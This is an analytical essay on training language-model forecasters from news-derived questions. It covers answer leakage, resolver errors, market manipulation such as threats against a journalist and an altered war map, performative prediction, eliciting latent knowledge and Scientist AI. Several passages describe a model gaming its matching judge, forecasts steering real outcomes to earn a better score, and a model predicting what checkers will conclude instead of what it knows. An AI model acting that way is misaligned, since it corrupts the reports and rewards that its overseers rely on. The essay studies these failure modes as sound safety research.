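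2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote up to three questions per article, each with some background, rules for settling it, and a short answer copied from the article. This produced 744,963 candidates.
3. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, rejected candidates that the article didn't clearly answer or that weren't about the future. It then kept the best question from each article, which left 157,260.
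4. The same model looked for wording that gave away the answer and rewrote it. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word. A program discarded any that still did, leaving 150,500.
5. The researchers dropped questions with numerical answers and those that resolved before 2024. The final set has 52,183 questions, 7% of the candidates.

One sample question in OpenForesight asks whom Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the answers are names of people or places. The last step removes questions with answers such as death tolls, prices and vote counts, so OpenForesight is of little use to someone who wants forecasts of quantities.

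The forecaster gives a name and a probability q that the name is right. Another language model then decides whether the name matches the article's answer, so that "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" counts as "Geoffrey Hinton". A right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score is

2pq − q²,

which is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Honesty pays, but guessing barely does. A guess with a 5% chance earns 0.0025 on average, and answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0 earns 0. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore add 1 point for a right answer, which raises the value of the 5% guess to 0.0525 and leaves the best q unchanged. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

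The researchers checked the matching by hand on 207 questions and agreed with the models' decisions in at least 95% of cases. But the matching model receives the forecaster's answer, so a forecaster could learn to write answers that the model wrongly accepts. The researchers used a different matching model for their tests, so such answers are less likely to have inflated the results.

### What OpenForecaster learned

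Chandak and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on OpenForesight and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They tested the result, OpenForecaster-8B, on 302 questions from May to August 2025, which they wrote using articles from five news outlets that had not supplied training articles. It named the right answer 33% of the time. It had a better Brier-type score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size, although several larger models were right more often. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it scored better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B, though none of these models is current.

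Training made the model less confident in its wrong answers. One question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025, and the correct answer was India. Before training, the model gave South Korea a probability of 85%. Later in training, it still chose a wrong country but gave that answer a probability of only 30%.

Training one copy of Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse. A second copy improved after training on 30,000 questions without leaked answers, and a third improved more with only 10,000 fully filtered questions. *Curating the Future*, the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes the decline to shortcuts in the unfiltered questions. Two in five contained their own answers, so the model could earn rewards by copying names from the question, which fails when the answer isn't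 there. The experiment is stronger evidence for removing leaks than for the other filters, because the fully filtered set also came entirely from *Forbes*.

Even a clean question of this kind reveals that the event will happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Ukraine's parliament votes on a new prime minister by 17 July, and a 90% chance that it picks Yulia Svyrydenko if it does. The chance that parliament picks her by that date is 72%. But the question exists only because an article reported the vote, so training rewards a forecast of 90%. The model learns to predict details such as who is chosen or where an event takes place, but gets no practice at predicting whether the event will happen.

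This may explain why training on 20,000 open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. The researchers therefore added some of those to the final training mix. The consistency tests also suggest this explanation. On average, the trained model's forecasts became more consistent with each other (by 15% according to the detailed results, though the main text says 44%), but its forecasts for an event and for its opposite became less consistent.

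### What hindsight does to a question

Yes-or-no questions written from old articles have a more obvious problem. Newspapers report that schools in Nevada are closing, and seldom that schools in Washington are open as usual. Suppose that an event has a 15% chance, and that a model is ten times as likely to write a question about it if it happened. The share of Yes answers among such questions is

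(0.15 × 10)/(0.15 × 10 + 0.85) ≈ 64%.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) sampled 500 resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, all on subjects that the news would cover, and 15% had resolved Yes. That rate is realistic for questions that people wrote in advance. A model trained on questions written from news articles would learn to forecast a 64% chance of Yes.

Questions written after the event can also give away the answer by being too specific. Paleka and colleagues found one in a dataset by Dai and colleagues that asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that in October, so the detail shows that the writer had read about the discovery and that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way,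 though they call the estimate subjective.

To measure how much such clues reveal, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer the questions without any news. It had no information about events in 2024, yet it correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions and up to 80% of those with four options, where guessing gets 25%. It scored 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, another forecasting site, where guessing gets 50%. They then rebuilt Dai and colleagues' system with a newer model and better instructions, and DeBERTa still got 55% of the four-option questions right. Better writing removes some of the clues, but a test like this is worth running before training on any generated set.

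Balancing the answers isn't enough. Paleka and colleagues had already given DeBERTa equal numbers of Yes and No questions. Dai and colleagues had added altered copies of their questions with the opposite answer. DeBERTa presumably learned to recognize which details came from an article and which a model had made up.

Some events reduce later coverage. If a company closes in the first quarter, few journalists write about it in the third, so nobody generates a question about its third-quarter revenue, which was zero. Suppose that 10 of 100 companies close, and that later articles lead to 20 questions about each surviving company but only two about each closed one. Only 20 of the 1,820 questions, or 1.1%, will be about closed companies, although 10% of the companies closed. A model trained on these questions would be too confident that businesses survive, even if the news had overrepresented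 closures when they happened.

Articles can also report events long after they happen. For each training question, Chandak and colleagues use the article's publication date as the resolution date, unless the question-writing model proposes an earlier one. When they had a model with web search look for the earliest possible resolution date of their candidate test questions, about 30% of the original dates were off by more than a month. The forecaster may read articles published until one month before the resolution date, so if the event happened two months before that date, those articles can contain the answer. They corrected the dates in the test set but decided that correcting the training set would be too expensive. The articles given to the forecaster therefore probably contain the answers to some of OpenForesight's training questions.

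### Writing the questions first

A model can't reveal the answer in a question it writes before the event. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, by Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the company FutureSearch, describes a system that wrote questions around the start of October 2025 about events due by the end of that year.

The system began with 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for large companies. AI agents with web search drafted one to seven questions from each text. They needed search because models working from memory produced questions about things like a space mission that had already been delayed to the next year. Other agents added precise rules for settling each question, which produced 14,073 complete questions. A third group graded them for quality, clarity and whether an agent could find the answer. Only questions with top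 grades on all three passed, and 1,499 remained after the system removed duplicates.

In January 2026, three Gemini 3 Pro agents resolved each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 on which they disagreed. The models resolved 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled five. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 by hand. Three of these had no valid answer, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the sources named in the question didn't publish the figures.

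Bosse and colleagues used this sample to estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. That is a good result for an automatic system, but three cases are too few to show that its rate is lower than Metaculus's, which is about 8%. Other expert forecasters rated 149 of the questions and considered 12 (8%) ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The resolver disagreed with the expert on four of the 100 questions. It gave one false Yes, one false No, and answers to two questions that it should have annulled. The researchers put its error rate at 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Its main weakness is that it almost never annuls questions that have no answer, so they receive labels that look like any other. At a rate of 3.9%, about 58 of the 1,499 questions needed annulling, but the resolver annulled only five. The Gemini agents alone would have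 annulled none.

### How often model resolvers are wrong

Resolvers do worse when they can't search for themselves. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three older or smaller models the same set of up to ten web sources for each of 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US betting exchange. Each model alone matched Kalshi's official answer on 81–82% of questions. A majority vote matched it on 83%, but would have matched it on about 91% if the models had made their mistakes independently. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to 76%, because confident models with wrong answers sometimes persuaded the others to abandon correct ones.

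Disagreement between models is a useful warning of errors, but it misses more than half of them. By Kota's figures, the majority vote made about 203 mistakes, and in about 114 of those all three models gave the same wrong answer.

Resolvers are also much more accurate on some subjects than others. Kota's best method was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) found a similar pattern on Polymarket questions, with GPT-4o right 89.3% of the time overall and 99.7% of the time on sports. People who submitted answers to UMA, the system that settles Polymarket's questions, were right 98.2% of the time. The test may overstate GPT-4o's accuracy. According to Kota, it included only questions with more than $100,000 in bets, which tend to get plenty of coverage, and nobody checked whether the outcomes were already in the model's training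 data.

Disputed questions are a harder test. When someone challenges an answer on UMA, holders of its digital tokens vote on the correct answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 such disputes, and the models agreed with the final ruling in 71–90% of cases. The researchers told the models to search only for information from before the vote, but this instruction is weak protection against leaks, so agreement could be lower without leaked information.

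These percentages measure different things. Wen and colleagues count agreement with a vote, and some votes settle matters of taste. For example, bettors traded more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit, then disputed whether his dark jacket and trousers counted as one. Kota counts agreement with an exchange's staff. Bosse and colleagues compare their resolver with a careful expert, which is the best of these standards, but the expert also relied on published sources. All three measures would miss an event that nobody reported.

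### When the resolver finds nothing

Many resolution errors begin when a search finds no report of the event. One of Kota's questions was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but the ten sources listed other hosts and didn't mention him, so all three models answered No. Another was whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise above 6,699.99 during 2025. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models again answered No because none of them confirmed the rise.

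A model with web search can make the same mistake. Bosse and colleagues' Gemini agents had to find out whether the US Treasury's sanctions office had added at least five people or organizations connected with Venezuela to its list. They found no sign of it on Google, so they wrongly concluded that it hadn't happened. The sanctions list would have settled the question, but current agents struggle with databases that require them to fill in a form.

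A resolver that finds no relevant article can answer No, wait for more articles, or discard the question. To compare these choices, take 1,000 months like district D's, with a reporting rate of 0.3. Journalists report 90 of the 300 massacres and 14 that never happened. Suppose they also publish articles confirming that another 70 months were peaceful. That leaves 826 months with no report either way, 210 of which had a massacre.

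| What the resolver does about silence | Yes labels | No labels | Forecast the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers No at once | 104 | 896 | 10% |
| Waits until late reports raise the reporting rate to 0.5, then answers No | 164 | 836 | 16% |
| Discards the question | 104 | 70 | 60% |

Settling a question as No when no article reports the event teaches the model that unreported events don't happen. This is nearly true for conspicuous events. Bosse and colleagues point out, for example, that everyone would hear about a US attack on Greenland. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, and reporters catch 99% of such events and invent none, the chance that it happened without being reported is 0.4% once no report appears. If reporters catch only 30% of such events, that chance is 23%.

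Waiting helps when a report is late, but not when it never appears. An automatic resolver built for UMA can answer "Too Early" instead of guessing when there is too little evidence. But a developer who waits must apply the same deadline to every question, or she reintroduces the bias toward early events that Lehmann describes.

Discarding questions produces the most accurate labels but, in this example, the worst forecasts. Nearly every remaining label is correct, but a massacre is much more likely to be reported than a peaceful month, so massacres are overrepresented among the remaining questions. The bias can run the other way on subjects where officials promptly deny things that didn't happen and keep quiet about things that did. When Kota kept only questions on which all three models agreed with high confidence, accuracy, the usual measure, rose to 97.9%. This also removed 53% of the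 questions, and probably a larger share of those about politics, on which the models disagreed nearly twice as often as on sports.

If the developer has audited similar districts, she can do better by labeling the silent months 0.25, the share of them that had a massacre (210 of 826), and keeping all 1,000 questions. Without an audit, she should at least record which of her No labels come from evidence and which come from silence.

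### Do resolution errors only add noise?

Turtel and colleagues argue that their resolver's errors only add noise, because it never sees the forecasts. But even random errors aren't always harmless.

Paleka and colleagues work out what random errors do to the log score in a simple case. True probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and random mistakes flip a share η of the labels. A forecaster who always reports the true probability then does worse than one who refuses to go below t or above 1 − t, where the best choice is

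t = 2η/(1 + 2η).

With 5% of labels wrong, t is about 0.09, so she should keep all her forecasts between 9% and 91%. She gains only 0.005 per question on average, so random errors at this rate do little harm except on questions about rare events.

The errors also seem to lean toward No. The resolver wrongly answered No on the television host, the stock index and the sanctions list because it found no confirmation. Neither Kota nor Bosse and colleagues count the errors in each direction across a large set, so the size of this lean is unknown. The expert's 100 questions included one false No. If about 29 of them were truly Yes, the share of true Yes questions that the resolver marks No could be anywhere from almost zero to about 18%.

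If these errors are more common on some subjects than others, a forecaster can learn the pattern from thousands of labels without observing the resolver, just as it can learn how rarely anyone reports on district D.

Forecasters and resolvers may also misread evidence in the same way. Another of Kota's questions asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three models, each from a different developer, inferred this but still answered No because no source explicitly reported that the bill had become law. Such a resolver would reward a forecaster for the same excessive caution.

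Turtel and colleagues use a resolver that discards unclear cases, which avoids some false No labels but creates the selection problem in the table. They don't report how many questions it discarded, how often it was wrong, or what it did when it found no report. These details would show whether their training set leans toward Yes or No.

Their rule dates each outcome by the earliest source that supports it, which is better than relying on the article that inspired the question. The rule works only if the search reaches far enough back, and their description suggests that the resolver settles questions mainly from sources published after the forecast. Such a resolver could miss a small newspaper's report from before the forecast and date the outcome too late, so the forecast would wrongly count as a prediction. When a question resolves to No because nothing was reported, there is no earliest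 source, so the date has to come from the question's deadline.

The best evidence for their claim is that the trained model also improved on Metaculus questions, which Gemini did not resolve. If the model had mainly learned Gemini's mistakes, it should have done worse on those questions. So the errors were probably not serious on well-covered subjects, which Metaculus questions tend to be about. The result provides little evidence about obscure subjects, where a lack of news reports is most misleading.

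A developer can check her resolver with fairly little work by resolving a sample of questions by hand. Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes per question, with some help from AI, so 300 questions would take about 65 hours. If the correct answer to 90 of them was Yes and the resolver missed 10% of those, she could estimate the miss rate to within about six percentage points. She should draw the sample from all the questions she generated, including those the resolver discarded.

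## When people or forecasts can change the report

The wrong labels described so far were accidents, but people also cause them on purpose, usually because they have bet on the answer. Suppose a gambler will win if fighting in district D kills at least 25 people in June. He could pay a militia to attack a village, pressure the regional newspaper to print a higher death toll, or influence whoever settles the bet. The attack would change the event, so the label would be correct. The other two methods are cheaper and safer for him, but they change only the report or the resolution and so produce a wrong label.

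### The missile near Beit Shemesh

On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, an explosion shook the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, wrote on its live blog that a missile had hit open ground outside the city and hurt nobody. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what happened next.

Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the market's rules, a missile that got through counted as a strike, but an intercepted one didn't, even if its remains landed in Israel and caused damage. So the answer was Yes if a missile had exploded in the forest and No if the explosion came from the debris of an intercepted one, a difference few ordinary readers would have cared about.

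Fabian's short post mattered so much because there was little other evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), a story from the *Washington Post*, reports that the Israeli military's daily summary mentioned no missile strikes on 10 March. The rules also said that No would win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours.

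When the day ended, about $200,000 was at stake. Bettors wagered another $7 million over the following days while they argued about the answer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the market was still open on 16 March, and bets on No were far cheaper than bets on Yes. Two bettors stood to win about $400,000 each if the answer was No, and a single correction by Fabian might have been enough to make it No.

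The first messages to Fabian politely asked him to correct his story. Then someone circulated a fake screenshot of an email in which he agreed to. A journalist at another outlet passed on a request from an acquaintance, who turned out to have bet on the market and offered the journalist a share of the winnings. Finally, a man calling himself Haim wrote that Fabian was about to cost him $900,000. He threatened to spend at least as much to "finish" Fabian, described Fabian's family, and offered him money to change the report.

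Fabian told the *Post* that he had considered giving in, since the detail hardly mattered, but he expected the bettors to come back with more demands. He went to the police instead and published his account. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. Fabian said in an NPR interview (KWIT, *People who had placed online bets on the war tried to get*) that the police had identified the sender from his phone number.

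The pressure didn't change this report, but it may affect others. Techdirt quotes Fabian as saying that bettors are now in the back of his mind whenever he reports on something. A reporter who leaves out a detail to avoid trouble lowers the reporting rate without publishing anything false. Fabian also told Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, that other journalists may already have changed articles. Nobody can tell how many, because a journalist who takes the money has good reason to keep quiet.

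### The map of Myrnohrad

An earlier case did produce a false report. Polymarket users had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. Under the rules in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, the answer was Yes if a map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, showed any part of one intersection in red by the deadline. Any later loss of control didn't count.

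Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that someone at ISW edited the map to show Russia in control of the intersection, although nothing else indicated such an advance. Polymarket paid the winners, some of whom profited by up to 33,000%. The edit was gone by morning, and Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town when the article came out.

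The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) called the edit unauthorized in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) and dated it to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts it most of a day earlier, but ISW's timing fits the market's deadline better. ISW then removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him. The motive remains unproven, and ISW's statement doesn't mention betting.

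Bettors also suspect manipulation in an earlier change to the map, made shortly before another market settled, that showed Russia taking a railway in Kupiansk. Two rival maps didn't show that advance, but this is weaker evidence of manipulation because mapmakers can honestly disagree about where a front line runs.

ISW corrected the Myrnohrad map within hours, but the question's rules made the false answer permanent. ISW now adds a note to the map while its staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final. A question that accepted only final maps would probably have resolved correctly.

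### Votes on the answer

A bettor can also influence how a market resolves without changing the report. When Polymarket users dispute an answer, holders of UMA's tokens vote on it, and their votes are weighted by how many tokens they have. According to The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, a Bloomberg analysis found that nine digital wallets held more than half of the tokens used in these votes.

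Voters on the losing side also forfeit some of their tokens to the majority, as Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* explains. The penalty is meant to reward honesty, but it has the same weakness as paying forecasters to agree with each other. A voter who expects the largest holders to choose Yes does best by choosing Yes too, regardless of what happened. By the time the *Post* wrote about the missile market, new bettors were in effect predicting the vote.

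### What a model learns from a manipulated answer

Developers have trained models on thousands of Polymarket questions, including 10,000 in the 2025 study. Such a model learns to predict the platform's answers, whether they came from accurate reports, altered maps or disputed votes.

One manipulated label can outweigh many correct ones if it records an unlikely event as having happened. A profit of 33,000% implies that the market gave the capture of the intersection a chance of about 0.3%. Suppose 0.003 was the right forecast, and during GRPO a model answers the question twice, with 0.003 and 0.02. If the label is 0, as it should be, the lower forecast earns 0.0004 more Brier reward than the higher one. If the label is 1, it earns 0.034 less. It takes about 86 correct labels on similar questions to offset the wrong one, or about 110 with the log score.

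Unlikely outcomes are also the most tempting to fake because bets on them pay the most. Suppose each question has a 0.5% chance of Yes, and manipulators turn 1% of the No answers into Yes. The best-scoring forecast is then about 1.5%, three times the true chance. A model might even learn to give unlikely military advances a higher chance when a large bet depends on a single map. That would help a gambler but mislead an aid agency planning an evacuation.

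Two known cases, only one of which clearly involved a false report, are weak evidence of how common manipulation is. Manipulation probably has a small average effect on a set of 10,000 questions, since most markets concern well-covered events or involve too little money to be worth manipulating. The risk is greatest when a lot of money depends on a single source. Developers who write their own questions, as Turtel and colleagues do, avoid Polymarket's votes, but they still rely on reporters and mapmakers, whom people with bets elsewhere may try to influence.

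### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also change an event unintentionally. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make failure more likely. This is called performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

Let g(q) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has published q. Her expected Brier score is the usual formula with g(q) in place of the fixed probability p:

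g(q)(1 − g(q)) + (g(q) − q)².

For ordinary events, the first term is uncertainty that the forecaster can't affect. Here she can reduce it by making the event more predictable.

Suppose that publishing 0.5 gives the bank a 50% chance of failing, and publishing 0.95 gives it a 95% chance. Either forecast becomes correct once she publishes it, but the first has an expected score of 0.25 and the second 0.0475. A forecaster trained on the results of her published forecasts would learn to say 0.95, and nearly all such banks would fail. A calibration test would not reveal the problem, since 95% of the banks she rated at 95% would fail.

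The score can also reward a forecast that is wrong even after accounting for its effect on the event. Suppose g(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q, so each extra ten points in the forecast add five to the chance of failure. The only self-confirming forecast is 0.6, which has an expected score of 0.24. If she publishes 1 instead, the chance rises only to 0.8, but her expected score improves to 0.20. The distortion is smaller when forecasts have less influence. With g(q) = 0.48 + 0.2q, the self-confirming forecast is again 0.6, and the best-scoring one is about 0.63.

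Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the best-scoring forecast generally differs from what the forecaster believes after publishing it. For yes-or-no questions, if there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, a score can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to one the forecaster still believes after publishing it (a self-confirming forecast). They also proved that this is impossible in general for questions with more than two outcomes. Even such a score would not settle which self-confirming forecast the bank's forecaster should publish.

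GRPO removes much of the incentive to steer events if all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose a developer publishes the average of four forecasts about a bank and later scores all four. If publishing the average made what happened to the bank easier to predict, all four rewards rise by the same amount, and GRPO removes that increase when it subtracts the group's average reward from each.

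Comparing models across different events restores the incentive to influence outcomes. If forecasts are self-fulfilling, and one version of a model publishes a 0.5 probability of failure for each of half a country's banks while another publishes 0.95 for each of the rest, a developer who keeps the version with the better Brier score will keep the one that causes more failures.

### What the safeguards leave exposed

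Training on past events prevents a model from influencing the outcomes it trains on, because no forecast made in 2026 can change what happened in 2024. But the record can still contain manipulated answers and the effects of earlier forecasts. If a published forecast helps cause a bank to fail, the next model will train on that failure as an ordinary event and may learn to predict that similar banks will fail. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring feedback from deployed models, but they did not test it in *Future-as-Label*.

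They also hide the forecasts from the resolver, but this blocks only the most direct way a forecast can influence the resolution. The people who threatened Fabian were trying to change what a resolver would read. Forecasts can also reach reporters, and Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* warns that prediction-market companies are trying to embed themselves in the news. If an article calls a result almost certain based on a market price or a model's forecast, a careless resolver could treat the article as confirmation of the result.

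Published forecasts can also influence a proxy. Suppose a developer scores a forecast against next week's market price, and traders who read the forecast move the price halfway toward it. An error of 0.2 is then measured as 0.1, so under squared-error scoring the model receives only a quarter of the penalty it should.

Requiring several independent sources is the best protection against a single altered report. If three maps each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. But news sources often copy each other. One person who wrote to Fabian complained that *The Economic Times*, an Indian news site, was already quoting his report. If all three sources repeat one report, the chance of a wrong answer is still 1%. Requiring two sources also makes the resolver miss events that only one source covers, which could be every event in district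 D.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule for training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of a model must not reward the model for the consequences of publishing its predictions. This rules out choosing between the two bank forecasters by their Brier scores after publication.

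The model can still predict those consequences. Before publishing a forecast q about the bank, a separate program asks the model how likely failure would be if it published q, and looks for a value that matches the answer:

q = Q(failure | the program publishes q),

where Q is the model's probability. If both 0.5 and 0.95 satisfy this condition, the program chooses between them by written criteria that people can inspect. The advantage is that people make this choice openly, instead of leaving it to whatever training happens to reward.

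If no forecast is self-confirming, the program can publish the one that comes closest, which may be a bad choice. Suppose a famine has a 60% chance, but any published forecast of 50% or more brings aid that cuts the chance to 5%. No forecast then matches the probability that results from publishing it. A forecast of 49% misses by 11 points and a forecast of 50% misses by 45, so the program would publish 49% or slightly more, and no aid would come. The proposed safety check might not block this, because it compares the risk of harm from publishing with the risk from saying nothing, and here the two are equal. The written criteria would therefore have to give weight to useful warnings as well as consistency.

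The rule also applies to one training run at a time. Bengio and colleagues allow the observed consequences of published predictions to enter the data for a later run, so a new model could learn from failures that an old one helped to cause. They assume that nobody has selected the training data to produce a harmful effect, and they do not analyze such attacks. Their design would record most sources as claims instead of facts, which might limit the damage from a false map. They have specified requirements for such a system but have not built one.

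Under this rule, a developer can't use the results of published forecasts to choose between models, although new questions are the safest test for leaked answers. She can still use new questions if she keeps the test forecasts private until the outcomes are known, because a forecast that nobody reads can't change the outcome, for example by starting a bank run.

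## Training a model to separate claims from facts

A model scored on reports learns to forecast about 10% for district D, where the true chance of 25 deaths is 30%. But predicting newspaper stories well requires information about both the fighting and the reporters, so the model's calculations may still include an estimate of the true risk. The developer would like the model to give that estimate when she asks about deaths.

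### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. To predict that footage, the model may have to represent the tampering, but nobody watching the footage would see it. The problem is how to train the model to report the tampering to people.

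If a developer trains a model on questions that people can check and rewards the answers they judge correct, the model can earn full reward either by answering from its own understanding of the world or by predicting what the checkers will conclude. The two methods give different answers only when the checkers are wrong, which is when the developer most needs the model's help.

In district D, the checkers are the resolver and the newspapers it reads. Suppose the developer avoids the district's bad labels by training only on district C, where reporters catch 90% of massacres, and even pays investigators to find out what really happened there. A model that forecasts events says 0.30 in district C, and one that forecasts reports says 0.284. If two forecasts differ by d and the larger one is the true chance p, the number of independent questions needed to tell them apart (by two standard errors)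 is about

16p(1 − p)/d².

For district C, that is about 13,000 questions. In district D, the same two models give 0.30 and 0.104, and about 90 investigated months are enough. Investigations are therefore most informative where reporting is worst, though they are probably also hardest to carry out there.

The developer might instead reward some other trait that separates the two methods. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward answers that are harder to predict or that respond more to changes in the model's internal state. A model that only simulates poorly informed people should give less varied answers. The counterexample is a model that uses its internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit what people can see. In district D, about 23% of the months without a newspaper report had a massacre. Such a model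 could answer Yes for a random 23% of those months. Its answers would vary as much as an honest model's but would be unrelated to which months had massacres.

### Rewriting sources as claims

Bengio and colleagues want to change the training data. They propose Scientist AI, a system whose training ignores the consequences of its predictions. A program would first turn every source into one of two kinds of record, and Scientist AI would train only on these records, never on raw text. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a completed computation, or a proven statement. Anything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something, and where and when.

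The newspaper story about district D would become "The regional newspaper reported on 24 June that fighting in district D had killed 31 people." That record is true even if the death toll is wrong. ACLED's entry for the same massacre would presumably become a claim by ACLED. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give an older example in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system. The Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. They also imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on the raw text would become more likely to say so itself, but one trained on the rewritten records should learn only more about the people who say it.

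The plain form, without a speaker, can also express a hypothesis, such as "Fighting in district D killed 25 or more people in June" when nobody has measured the death toll. The model treats this statement as a latent variable, a quantity it never observes and has to infer from other information.

Training on claims works roughly as follows:

1. The model meets a record such as "The newspaper reported x."
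2. A component called the Explainer proposes latent variables that could account for the record, for example that the reporter relied on a militia's press office. One of them must always be x itself.
3. The main component, the Predictor, gives each of these variables a probability.
4. Training adjusts the Predictor according to how well the variables and their probabilities explain the records.

The model therefore has to repeatedly predict both whether a claim was true and whether someone made it. Afterward, the developer can ask it for either prediction. In May, an ideal version would correctly give x a probability of 0.30 and "A newspaper will report x" a probability of 0.104.

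The paper gives requirements for this rewriting and for the training method, but no finished algorithm for either. The training method must have the Bayesian posterior as its only optimum. This posterior is the set of probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from the data and some initial assumptions, and nobody can calculate it exactly for a realistic dataset. Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, since it would already have trained on text that doesn't separate claims from facts. But they suggest that fine-tuning one on rewritten data could provide early evidence.

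Sorting the records into claims and facts will need judgment. Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a fact, yet they treat scientific theories that people communicate as claims. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* counts "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Few people would object to either example, but an investigator's count of graves in district D could be a measurement or a claim by the investigator. The rule is to record doubtful cases as claims, which is sensible because recording a false statement as a fact would do more damage than recording a true one as a claim. However, the rule could leave the model with almost no facts about district D.

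### Two sources of different reliability

Suppose the model has two sources on district D. The regional newspaper reports 30% of massacres, and also reports a massacre in 2% of the months without one. A militia's social media channel claims a massacre after 60% of the real ones, but also in 30% of the months without one. Let x be the statement that 25 or more people died, and suppose x has a probability of 0.3 before the model reads either source.

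If the sources' errors are independent given what happened, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of x by one ratio for each source. The ratio is the chance that the source would behave this way if x were true, divided by the chance if x were false. When the channel claims a massacre and the newspaper is silent, the odds are

(0.3/0.7) × (0.6/0.3) × (0.7/0.98) ≈ 0.61,

which is a probability of 38%.

| Newspaper | Channel | Share of months | Probability of x |
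|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a massacre | Claims a massacre | 5.8% | 93% |
| Reports a massacre | Silent | 4.6% | 79% |
| Silent | Claims a massacre | 33.2% | 38% |
| Silent | Silent | 56.4% | 15% |

The probabilities average 30%, as they should, when weighted by how often each row occurs. A resolver that relies only on the newspaper would label every month in the last two rows "No", although 70% of the massacres happened in those months.

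The accuracy of these probabilities depends on how well the model estimates each source's reliability. If it treated the channel as being as reliable as the newspaper, it would put the third row at 82% instead of 38%. The model also has to learn which sources copy others. One newspaper report raises the probability of x to 87%. If a second newspaper reprints the story, the probability should stay at 87%, but a model that treated the two reports as independent would raise it to 99%. Similarly, in the flat-Earth example, a model will treat a million posts as weak evidence only if it has learned that the people posting aren't checking independently.

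A model that has only newspaper stories can't distinguish a dangerous district with poor coverage from a safer one with good coverage. If a 10% risk and a 30% risk fit the stories equally well, and the model starts out considering them equally likely, it will give x a probability of 20%, and more stories from the same newspaper won't change that. This answer is honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because it follows from the data and the initial assumptions, but it is wrong if the risk is 30%. The method can stop a model from assuming that a district without stories is peaceful, but somebody still has to collect better evidence, for example through audits, to find out how much goes unreported.

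### What "x is true" might come to mean

The model never observes a latent variable, so no label fixes what "x is true" refers to. The model might learn to use that phrase for another quantity that explains the claims just as well, such as "x is widely reported". The developer would then ask about deaths and get a forecast of news coverage, which is the problem she started with. I think this is the most serious objection to the proposal.

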